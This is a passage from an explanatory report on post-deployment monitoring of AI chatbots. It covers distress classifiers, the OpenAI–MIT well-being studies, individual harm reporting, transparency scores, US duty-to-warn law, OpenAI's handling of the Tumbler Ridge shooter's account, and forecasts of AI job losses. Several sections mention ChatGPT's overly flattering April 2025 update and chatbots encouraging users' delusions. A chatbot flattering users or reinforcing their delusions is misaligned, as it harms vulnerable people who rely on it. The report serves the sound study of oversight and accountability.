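Having clinicians review a random sample of the people the classifier flagged would be cheaper. If they reviewed 400 people and found that half were in distress, the true share would probably be between 45% and 55%. The estimate would then be 113,000 to 138,000 people, if the classifier catches 80% of cases. The 80% figure is harder to check, because only about one in 4,000 of the people the classifier did not flag would be in distress.

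Clinical review requires someone to read the private conversations of people who may be in crisis, which automated analysis is supposed to avoid. Experts also disagree. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time.

Trends can be misleading too. If the classifier in the example wrongly flags 0.1% of users throughout, a rise in the share it flags from 0.20% to 0.25% means that the share of users in distress has risen by half, not by a quarter. But if the rate of wrong flags rose instead, perhaps because users had started discussing a television drama about suicide, the share in distress may not have changed.

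OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had led to 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's own standards in several kinds of sensitive conversation. This is useful evidence about the chatbot's behaviour, but it does not show what happened to users, because someone can receive a good reply and still be in danger.

### Surveys linked to usage

A developer can learn how people feel by asking them and what they do by studying its logs. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used both methods in a joint project that they reported in March 2025. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations. The classifiers looked for emotional cues, such as a user expressing loneliness or ChatGPT using a pet name, and no person read the conversations.

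The researchers compared very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with randomly chosen voice users. They invited both groups to answer 11 questions and linked the 4,076 responses to the classifiers' results. People who agreed with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" tended to have more conversations in which they expressed affection or sought support. This suggests that the classifiers detected something real, although the comparison included only about 400 people.

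Emotional use was concentrated in a small group. Among about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would have hidden these people, and a small random sample might have missed them.

Survey results depend on who answers. The invitation appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although voice mode was at first available only on phones. The people who felt worst may have ignored it or been especially keen to respond, and the researchers had no way to tell which. Linking answers to usage data helps a little, because a developer can then check whether respondents use the product differently from non-respondents, though not whether they feel different.

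### The OpenAI–MIT randomised trial

The other half of the project was an experiment, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports in full. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. This made nine groups, with about 109 people in each by the end.

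Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. After adjusting for how long people used ChatGPT, the researchers found both voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than the text group. The differences were small, with regression coefficients between 0.03 and 0.11 for outcomes scored on scales of 1 to 4 or 1 to 5. The advantage faded among people who used the chatbot for longer.

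In a month-long randomised trial, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. This was the trial's most widely relevant finding, but its cause is unclear because the researchers randomised who used voice and let participants choose how long to talk. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more.

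Adjusting for time also complicates the comparison between voice and text. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people with text. If a more engaging voice leads people to use ChatGPT longer, and longer use does harm, then comparing people who used it for the same length of time leaves out part of the harm. A developer deciding whether to release a new voice needs to know its total effect, including the effect of longer use.

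The trial had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the change of season could explain both changes.

Dropouts are another concern, because only 981 of the 2,539 people the researchers recruited completed the study. If people who found the chatbot upsetting were more likely to leave, the results would look better than they should. The heaviest user who stayed averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial is also of little use for understanding people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

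### Does the chatbot cause the harm?

Distressed people may seek out chatbots, in which case distress would be common among users even if the chatbot had no effect on them or was helping. OpenAI's estimates therefore cannot show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, although they do show that it needs to respond well to people in crisis.

The OpenAI–MIT project shows how users' choices can make usage data misleading. In ordinary use, voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers for emotional cues 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations did. But in the trial, where participants could not choose between voice and text, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations. Phang and colleagues concluded that people who want emotional engagement tend to choose voice.

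The trial data also suggest that loneliness and use could each affect the other. People who socialised less at the start later used ChatGPT slightly more (correlation −0.09). People who used it more had a larger drop in socialising by the end (correlation −0.22). Both links are weak, and the stronger one accounts for about 5% of the variation between people.

A before-and-after comparison can be just as misleading. Participants who socialised least at the start tended to socialise more by the end, but people with unusually low scores tend to move back towards the average whatever they do, partly because some of them were having a bad week when the study began. A company could still present the increase as proof that its chatbot helps isolated people.

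To show that a chatbot caused an effect, a developer would have to estimate what would have happened to the same people without it. The most reliable way is to choose at random who gets access and who has to wait, then follow both groups for several months. The analysis should count everyone in the group they were assigned to, even if they stop using the chatbot, because those who stop may be the ones it affected most.

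This works for common problems such as loneliness, but studying rare crises requires far more participants. Suppose that 0.125% of people without a chatbot are in severe distress in a given week, and that using one raises this to 0.15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, a trial would need about 345,000 people in each group. A trial the size of the OpenAI–MIT one would have only one or two cases in total.

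Only a developer can easily run an experiment that large, and doing so may not be acceptable. Phang and colleagues believe that experiments on people's emotional well-being should include only those who know about them and have opted in. This protects users, but those who volunteer may be less vulnerable than those who do not.

A more practical option is to compare two versions of the product, as developers already do in A/B tests. OpenAI's test of its April 2025 update could have compared signs of distress and dependence as well as ratings and usage. This would show whether the new version is worse than the old one, which a developer needs to know before releasing an update to everyone, though it would not show whether ChatGPT is good for people overall. The classifier would have to work equally well on both versions, because a more affectionate chatbot may trigger it more often even if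 the users are no different.

### Reports from individuals

A developer can only run classifiers and surveys for harms it has already thought of. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting people report their own bad experiences with a particular AI system. The developer, a hospital that uses the system, or an independent body could run the scheme. The operator would combine the reports over time, look for patterns and act when a pattern is serious enough.

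They partly model this on the US system for reporting problems after vaccination. Patients describe what happened and which vaccine they received. Health officials then compare how often people report a given problem with how often it normally occurs, and investigate if the number is unusually high. For example, they investigated reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination.

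People who do not appear in the chat logs can report problems, including ones that the user does not recognise. Someone whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged may be delighted with it, but their sister may notice the harm and report it. Applicants rejected for a bank loan could report suspected discrimination even though they never used the bank's software. Reports from hospital staff could reveal that an AI tool for writing up appointments makes mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule.

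Social media already serves as a crude public reporting system for AI faults, as it did in April 2025 when users complained about ChatGPT's flattery. Dai and colleagues point out that these complaints spread unusually easily because the flattery affected nearly everyone and the screenshots were funny. A fault that affects a few hundred people with a rare illness would probably not go viral, however serious it was. The researchers know of no public reporting system like the one they propose in mainstream use for AI. Existing incident databases mostly collect news stories, which are too few and too varied to reveal a pattern in one product.

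Reports alone cannot establish how common a harm is or what caused it. Suppose a reporting scheme receives 100 reports about a chatbot in March and 300 in April. The chatbot may have become more harmful, or it may have three times as many users, or a newspaper may have published a story about the scheme. Many people who are harmed will never report it, and some who do will be wrong about the cause. A sudden rise is a reason to investigate, perhaps by running a classifier over a random sample of conversations from before and after the rise. Outside organisations can rarely do this because they don't have the conversations or the number of users.

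### What developers publish

The best-known measure of AI developers' transparency is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

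The fall is partly due to changes to the index. The researchers replaced many of the questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14. Still, some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to share.

Companies scored particularly badly on how people use their models, with an average of 25%, and on impact, with 29%. The impact questions cover which products use the model, how many people and which organisations use it, and whether the company has assessed its benefits. A company could therefore get full marks without checking whether its chatbot harms users' well-being, for example by making them dependent.

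*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources published afterwards, mostly by outsiders. It scored their level of detail from 0 to 3 in seven areas of social impact, including bias, privacy, environmental effects and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

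That gap probably exaggerates the difference in quality. The researchers found the outside papers by searching for work on these seven areas, so nearly all of them contained some detail, whereas a developer's report scored zero in every area it left out. The decline over time is more worrying, because it is measured against developers' own earlier reporting. Meta, for example, gave detailed results on bias for its early language models but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent one. Reporting on environmental impact also fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although developers had already shown that they could do it.

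Reuel and colleagues left out effects on people and society, such as loss of trust or growing inequality, because these depend on how people use a model. Their study and the transparency index therefore don't show how many developers publish evidence about distress and dependence, as OpenAI and Anthropic have. Those two companies chose what to measure and when to publish the results, so their published studies may not be typical even of their own internal work.

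A newer scorecard, *Silent Updates* (2026), covers what developers disclose after release. *Silent Updates* cautions that a low score means the public cannot verify what a company does, and is not evidence of misconduct. This applies to all such scores. A company may, for example, have measured dependence carefully and kept the results to itself. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages developers from releasing usage data even when it would serve the public. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that social impact evaluations often happen only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us".

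## Deciding when a known danger requires a warning

When a developer finds a danger through monitoring, it has to decide whether to warn people. US product law has a detailed test for this decision. The test was designed for physical goods, and it suits a chatbot that its developer hosts much better than a model that anyone can download.

### The section 10 test

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "Restatements" that summarise US law. Courts don't have to follow them but often do. Under section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a seller is liable for harm it caused by not warning people after the sale, if a reasonable person in its position would have warned them. That is the case when four conditions hold:

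1. The product poses a substantial risk to people or property, and the seller is aware of this or ought to be.
2. The seller can identify the people it might warn, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The duty can apply even if the product was not defective when the company sold it. Before a jury can consider a claim, the judge must find evidence for all four conditions.

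In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire applied the test to a golf car. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell off the back of one at a racetrack. The manufacturer, Textron, had put a warning on the dashboard, which was no use to someone riding on the back. Three years before the accident, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in a similar fall asked Textron to put a warning on the back. A Textron lawyer asked for more details but apparently did not pass the request on. Textron argued that Jenks already knew the danger. The court replied that the test depends on what a reasonable seller would assume, not on what the victim knew, and it let the claim go to trial.

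Many states now recognise a post-sale duty to warn through court rulings, statutes or both, according to the law firm Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the post sale duty to warn* (2016). Other states recognise no such duty, but a developer there can still use the four conditions as a guide to what a careful company would do.

### Applying the test to AI

A chatbot's developer can hardly deny knowing about a risk that it has measured with its own classifiers. It may also have to answer for what it should have known, so a complaint that a support agent closed without telling anyone could count against it. Deciding whether a risk is "substantial" is harder, because the word has no number attached. Suppose 125,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users are in severe distress, and the chatbot will cause a serious injury to one in 1,000 of them. The expected number of injuries is 125. The risk is one in 1,000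 for a user in distress, but only one in 800,000 for the average user. A company that wanted to stay silent would quote the figure for the average user, though the expected number of injuries is harder to dismiss.

The developer of an open-weight model has no logs of how others use it, but it can test its own copy and read what others discover. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the duty might also cover what other people do to a model. If the maker of an image generator learns that people are training it further on images of child sexual abuse, it may have to warn or add safeguards. Sharkey relies on a US Supreme Court ruling that an equipment manufacturer could be liable for not warning about asbestos parts that another company added. That precedent is weaker for AI than it looks, because it was a maritime case and the Court limited its rule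 to equipment that requires the dangerous part, while image generators don't require images of abuse.

A developer can easily identify users who have accounts, although it needs a classifier to guess which of them are at risk. It is harder to tell whether they are unaware of the danger. The law firm Reed Smith (1998) points out that there is no duty to warn of risks that are obvious or generally known. A developer might argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, but a person can know that without knowing that a chatbot might strengthen a delusion over several weeks. The developer of an open-weight model often cannot identify the people who run it, let alone the people they affect. It may know which companies host the model or build products on it, and those companies can pass on a warning.

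A chatbot's developer can put a notice in front of most active users within days, but someone in a psychotic episode may be unable to recognise that it applies to them. If a developer warns of a danger in an open-weight model, a company that has built a product on the model can switch to a safer version. But a person who downloaded the model to misuse it will ignore the warning, and the victim of a deepfake can do little in response to one.

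Manufacturers have most feared the burden of warning. *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003) quotes Henderson and Twerski, two law professors who helped draft the Restatement, calling post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty". A company that sold a machine 30 years ago may have to trace the machine's third owner. The developer of a hosted chatbot avoids this problem because it can send a notice for almost nothing and retire old versions. The developer of an open-weight model can cheaply post a notice where people download it, but people may keep using old copies indefinitely.

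A hosted chatbot therefore often meets all four conditions, while an open-weight model is likely to meet them only for the businesses its developer can identify.

### A worked decision

Suppose the chatbot in the example above will seriously injure 125 people over the next year. A warning that protects 2% of those at risk would prevent 2.5 injuries, and one that protects 20% would prevent 25.

The share of users a warning protects depends on how many see it, take it in and act on it. If 80% of users see a notice, a quarter of them take it in, and a tenth of those change what they do, the notice protects 2% of users. If showing it during a risky conversation raises each of the last two fractions to a half, it protects 20%.

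The developer needs evidence about which of these is closer to the truth, and cannot get it from the law. ALFA International's *What is the "Heeding Presumption" in Products Liability Warnings Cases?* describes a rule under which a court may presume that an injured person would have followed a proper warning unless the defendant shows otherwise. Because this rule only determines who has to prove what in a lawsuit, it is not evidence of how often people follow warnings.

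An experiment would not easily settle the question either. If the developer showed the better warning to a random half of its users for a year, it would expect about 50 injuries in that half and 62 in the other. Chance alone often produces a gap that large, so the experiment would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the benefit. It would also withhold the warning from half the users. The developer could instead compare two wordings over a few weeks and measure something more common than injury, such as whether people end a risky conversation or contact someone who can help.

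Warnings can also do harm. A user who is scared by a warning and stops using the chatbot may miss its advice to call an ambulance. The developer can limit this harm by warning only the users its classifier flags. But in the previous section's example, the classifier flagged 200,000 people, half of them wrongly, and missed 25,000 who were in distress.

| Who gets the warning | People not in distress who get it | Injuries prevented (2% or 20% protected) | The warning does net harm if it injures more than this share of people not in distress |
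|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 million users | 99,875,000 | 2.5 or 25 | 1 in 40 million, or 1 in 4 million |
| The 200,000 flagged users | 100,000 | 2 or 20 | 1 in 50,000, or 1 in 5,000 |

Warning only the flagged users prevents slightly fewer injuries, but side effects would have to be about 800 times as common before the warning did more harm than good. The drawback is that the developer has to tell individuals that it suspects they are unwell.

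A repair may prevent more injuries than either warning. Suppose a change to the model would prevent 60% of the injuries, or 75 a year. Each week of delay would allow about 1.4 injuries that the repair would have prevented. If staff put off the repair for two weeks while arguing over the wording of the weaker warning, the delay would result in more injuries than that warning could prevent in a year. If the repair will take six months, though, the stronger warning would prevent about 12 injuries in the meantime, and the developer should both issue it and make the repair.

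These figures are all based on the assumption that the chatbot causes all the injuries. If it causes only a fifth of them, and the rest would have happened anyway, the better warning prevents 5 injuries instead of 25.

### How much evidence is enough

As Sharkey describes, US drug law requires manufacturers to add a warning to a drug's label "as soon as there is reasonable evidence of an association" between the drug and a serious hazard, even if no one has proved that the drug is the cause. Drug trials can miss side effects, especially rare ones, just as tests before release can miss a chatbot's rare failures.

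Section 10 is less clear on this point. A seller must warn if it knows or should know that its product "poses" a substantial risk, and a company could argue that a mere association is not yet a risk its product poses. Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* quotes New Jersey's highest court, which similarly wrote of a "newly-discovered danger". But the court also included dangers the manufacturer should have discovered, so a company there can't delay the duty by declining to investigate.

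The main argument for warning early is that a company can withdraw a mistaken warning but cannot undo a death. Proof can also take years, and the company that would have to produce it may not act quickly. Hospitals with a Therac-25, for example, could have benefited from hearing about the Hamilton burn long before anyone knew what caused it.

People who would rather wait before issuing a warning point out that a company with hundreds of millions of users will always find alarming associations, many of them due to chance. If it announces each one, users will stop reading the warnings. An early warning may also confuse cause and effect. If lonely people seek out a chatbot and it helps them, a warning that it causes loneliness could drive away the people who benefit most.

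The right standard of proof depends on what the warning would achieve, so it differs from one danger to another. Suppose a warning would prevent 25 injuries a year if the danger is real, and would cause 4 through needless alarm whether the danger is real or not. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the warning is worthwhile when 25p is greater than 4, which means when p is above 16%. A company that insisted on 95% certainty would wait far too long. But if the warning would prevent only 2.5 injuries, it would do more harm than good even if the danger were certain. A company therefore needs less evidence to justify a better warning.

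Waiting for more evidence makes sense if the evidence will arrive soon. In this example, if the danger is real, waiting for a three-month study would lead to about six injuries, and waiting for a two-week check would lead to about one.

Henderson and Twerski would require anyone who sues over a missing warning to propose a "reasonable alternative warning", according to Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship. A developer's staff could likewise try drafting a warning before deciding whether to issue one. If they can't write a sentence that would help users protect themselves, they probably don't know enough to warn the public yet. They may still know enough to tell a regulator, or to switch off a feature while they investigate.

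### Why a warning does not replace a repair

A warning leaves the danger in place and relies on users to avoid it. That can be reasonable for a ladder, but it is less reasonable for a chatbot whose most vulnerable users may be confused, suicidal or 13 years old, and it does nothing for an applicant whom a hiring tool rejects unfairly. In the worked example, 100 of the 125 people were still injured even with the better warning. The Restatement's commentary similarly says that a company should design a risk out of a product if it reasonably can, instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place.

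Warnings can also create false confidence. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, set up more than a dozen teenage accounts linked to parents and used them to talk openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. OpenAI had advertised alerts to parents about dangerous chats, but the testers received none from these conversations. A parent who relies on such alerts may watch less closely than one who was never promised them. The institute called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer them a safe version.

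Withdrawing a system is the strongest response, but it also takes the system away from people who were using it safely. Withdrawal is easiest to justify when an earlier version is available, as when OpenAI replaced an overly flattering version of GPT-4o with the previous one in April 2025. Users may still need a warning after a repair. Someone whose delusion the flattering version had encouraged would still have the delusion after the rollback, and learning that the chatbot had been faulty might have helped them.

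### When the danger is a user

Monitoring sometimes reveals a danger from a user, who may be planning to hurt someone, rather than from the system. Unlike a warning about a system, which goes to many people and discloses nothing about any of them, a warning about a user goes to the police or an intended victim and discloses private conversations. If it is wrong, it can lead to an innocent person being jailed. Section 10 does not fit this case well because it concerns risks that a product poses.

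One incident can involve both a faulty system and a dangerous user. For example, a chatbot may have encouraged a user's violent plans, and the user remains a danger to others even if the developer fixes or withdraws the chatbot.

The leading US case on dangerous people concerns a therapist. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, then released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

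In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients threaten. The duty arises when a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else. Meeting it may mean warning that person, telling the police or taking some other step. The defendants objected that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and that patients would stop confiding in them. The majority decided that saving lives justified the risk of some unnecessary warnings. A dissenting judge thought the ruling would lead to more violence, because fewer dangerous people would get treatment.

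The ruling does not directly cover AI companies, because it rests on the relationship between therapist and patient. Users may make similar confessions to a chatbot, but its developer has not examined them and has far more people to assess. Suppose one in 10 million of a chatbot's 800 million weekly users is planning an attack. If the developer identified 90% of them and wrongly reported one in 100,000 of the other users, the police would receive 72 correct reports and about 8,000 false ones. In 1980, California's supreme court also declined to extend the duty to threats against the general public, with no identifiable victim. Many of the threats a developer sees may be of this kind.

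### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the shooter's account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to report it. OpenAI banned the account but did not see "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for going to the police. The shooter then used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities released her name.

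OpenAI staff had considered alerting the Canadian police at the time (Osman, 2026, *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). People who were at the school are suing OpenAI, alleging that its investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations team overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies that public relations played any part or that the head of that team was involved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police. The Government of British Columbia (2026) describes what the shooter wrote as "explicit, flagged threats", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description.

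The word "imminent" in OpenAI's rule probably mattered a great deal. An attack eight months away is not ordinarily considered imminent, so OpenAI could have interpreted the messages and applied its rule correctly and still failed to report a future killer. The Tarasoff standard, a serious danger of violence, does not require the attack to be imminent.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for reporting users. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company found it today. But OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still describes the threshold as an "imminent and credible risk". If the company would now report a user eight months before an attack, "imminent" is the wrong word for its threshold, and its reviewers need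 a clearer one.

O'Leary also wrote that work with experts on the criteria began "several months ago", which seems to mean before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in use by the time of the shooting, OpenAI might have caught the case by applying them to accounts it had already banned. A developer that changes its threshold should routinely recheck banned accounts against the new one. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Canada's AI minister said OpenAI had agreed to recheck old cases, but that the company did not specifically confirm this.

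A lower threshold will produce more false alarms. OpenAI made over 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but it did not give figures for earlier quarters or say how many reports led to charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). One case that OpenAI cited as a success involved a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The report may have saved the boy's life or led to the jailing of a man who never meant to harm him. ChatGPT's replies would help investigators judge which is true, because they show what the user was responding to.

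OpenAI is also adding responses less severe than calling the police. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which someone is fixated on violence, and that since July OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes a teenager's account over violence. These steps harm an innocent user much less than an arrest would, so OpenAI needs less evidence to justify them. They also protect other people less, as the shooter's second account showed.

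For now, companies mostly set these thresholds themselves. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, argues that restricting who can use chatbots would not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour. A Canadian bill introduced in June 2026 would require crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), though much depends on the details. OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027. To judge OpenAI's threshold, readers would need to know how many of the people it reported turned out to be dangerous, and how many of those it decided not to report went on to hurt someone.

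## Warning about job losses and other society-wide effects

Suppose an insurance company replaces 200 claims clerks with AI agents. The clerks may never have used the agents, and the developer had no way to know who they were. If the developer had withdrawn its model, the insurer could have bought a competitor's. A notice that AI may take people's jobs would not have helped the clerks much either. They could have retrained as electricians, but they could not tell whether their own jobs would go. If millions of office workers did the same, there would not be enough electrical work for them all.

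Job losses fit badly with the legal test for product dangers, which requires that the seller can identify the people at risk and that those people can act on a warning. A warning about job losses is also a forecast, since nobody can count the jobs that AI will eliminate by 2030, whereas a developer can estimate how many of its users are in distress today. ACM's principle 2.7, on public understanding of computing, fits such effects better, but it doesn't specify when a worry becomes serious enough to announce.

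Governments need time to act on a forecast. In its economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) points out that many US states pay unemployment benefits through outdated systems, which took months to deliver emergency extensions during the pandemic. Replacing those systems would be worthwhile even if AI destroyed few jobs, so a warning that prompts a government to replace them needs less evidence than one that prompts a student to give up law.

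### Dario Amodei's forecast

The best-known warning about jobs came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He said AI's producers have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He thought most workers were unaware of the danger and that a warning would leave them slightly better off.

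*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amodei's emphasis has shifted several times since. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay. In May he talked about productivity instead, saying that if AI does 90% of a job, people can spend all their time on the other 10% and get about ten times as much done. In June he argued that significant, lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

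In late November, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) described Amodei as warning that AI could replace "some" entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. "Some" may be the reporter's word. If it is a fair paraphrase, the forecast is now much weaker, because the loss of a few hundred jobs would make it true, and its deadline has moved from May 2030 to November 2031. Revising a forecast is reasonable when the evidence changes, but Amodei attached no probability to the original, so it is hard to tell how much his view has changed.

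### What has happened to jobs so far

Anthropic's own economists have found little sign of job losses. In March 2026 Anthropic published a study that scored occupations' exposure to AI by how much of their work people already do with Claude, giving full automation twice the weight of assistance. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%. The economists compared the most exposed quarter of US workers with the 30% who had no exposure. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates had hardly changed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The method could detect a change of about one percentage point, so it would have caught a doubling of unemployment among the exposed workers from 3% to 6%.

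AI may have slowed the hiring of young workers. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, though this was barely statistically significant, and some of those people may have gone back to school or taken other jobs. A hiring slowdown can easily go unnoticed in unemployment figures, because a graduate who has never worked as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

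Other research on AI and jobs has also found mixed results. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in summer 2026, even under a wider definition that included more people who wanted a job. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no clear sign in October that AI was affecting employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). But Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* describes payroll data from a Stanford project in which early-career jobs shrank by 2.7% during 2026, while jobs for people aged 35 to 40 grew by 1.6%.

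*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes the report with the largest estimate. According to that report, the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019, a shortfall of about 4.5%. Its researchers think companies are hiring less rather than dismissing people. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The gap's size also depends on the trend they chose. White-collar employment has actually fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

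OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) classifies 18% of US jobs as facing relatively high automation risk, 24% as likely to reorganise, 12% as able to grow with AI, and 46% as facing less immediate change. OpenAI does not present these as predictions of job losses. It found that unemployment had risen more since early 2024 in some less exposed occupations than in those at greatest risk, but its chief economist wrote that there was "still potential for broader disruption".

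None of this refutes Amodei's original forecast, which runs until May 2030. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 and would have to rise by about six points in four years to reach 10%. In the recession of 2007–09, it rose by five points in about two years. But the evidence so far gives the forecast little support. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, predicted in July 2026 that unemployment would not be "noticeably higher" after a year, "at least not because of AI". If he is right, the rise Amodei forecast would have to happen in under three years, between July 2027 and May 2030.

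In September 2026 Anthropic's economists published three scenarios for the US in 2030, which Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* summarises:

| Scenario | GDP compared with an economy without AI | Unemployment | Workers' share of income (about 60% today) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Within the historical range | 59.4% |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Within the historical range | 56.1% |
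| Extreme | 32.4% higher | Above typical recession levels | 45.2% |

Amodei's 10–20% figure best fits the extreme scenario, in which AI outperforms people at the vast majority of knowledge work and does nearly all of it without them. Some outside economists who reviewed the model considered this scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what is already visible. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on.

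### What critics say about such warnings

When a company warns that its technology will replace workers, it also tells employers that the technology can do those workers' jobs. Amodei gave his 2025 interview after a day on stage promoting Claude's ability to write code. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh*, sees no evidence that AI is replacing large numbers of knowledge workers, and points to the document Anthropic filed before its stock market debut. In it, Anthropic valued the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025 and described making them more productive as its near-term opportunity. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending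 regulation to serve a company's own interests.

Amodei replies that sceptics should ask what happens if the warnings are right. This is fair, since someone with a financial interest in a claim can still be right, but anyone could use the same reply to defend any alarming claim. He gave better evidence of his sincerity by suggesting a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue AI companies earn from their models, which he said was not in his economic interest.

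People with less of a commercial interest in AI have given similar warnings. Platformer reports that more than 200 economists, AI researchers and others signed a statement in 2026 that the risks of AI include "large-scale job displacement". They included the Nobel-winning economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who had been prominent AI sceptics. Executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. The statement does not estimate how many jobs will be lost, so it supports Amodei's worry but not his figures.

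The lack of published evidence is harder to defend. Axios reported no calculation behind Amodei's numbers. A developer knows things that outsiders do not, such as what its unreleased models can do and how fast its customers are automating work. This knowledge is the best reason to take its forecast seriously, but it also makes the forecast hard to check. Anthropic has since published far more, including the March study and the scenarios, but these do not show how likely Amodei's outcome is. In its June framework, Anthropic conceded that it could not confidently predict what AI will be able to do even a few years ahead.

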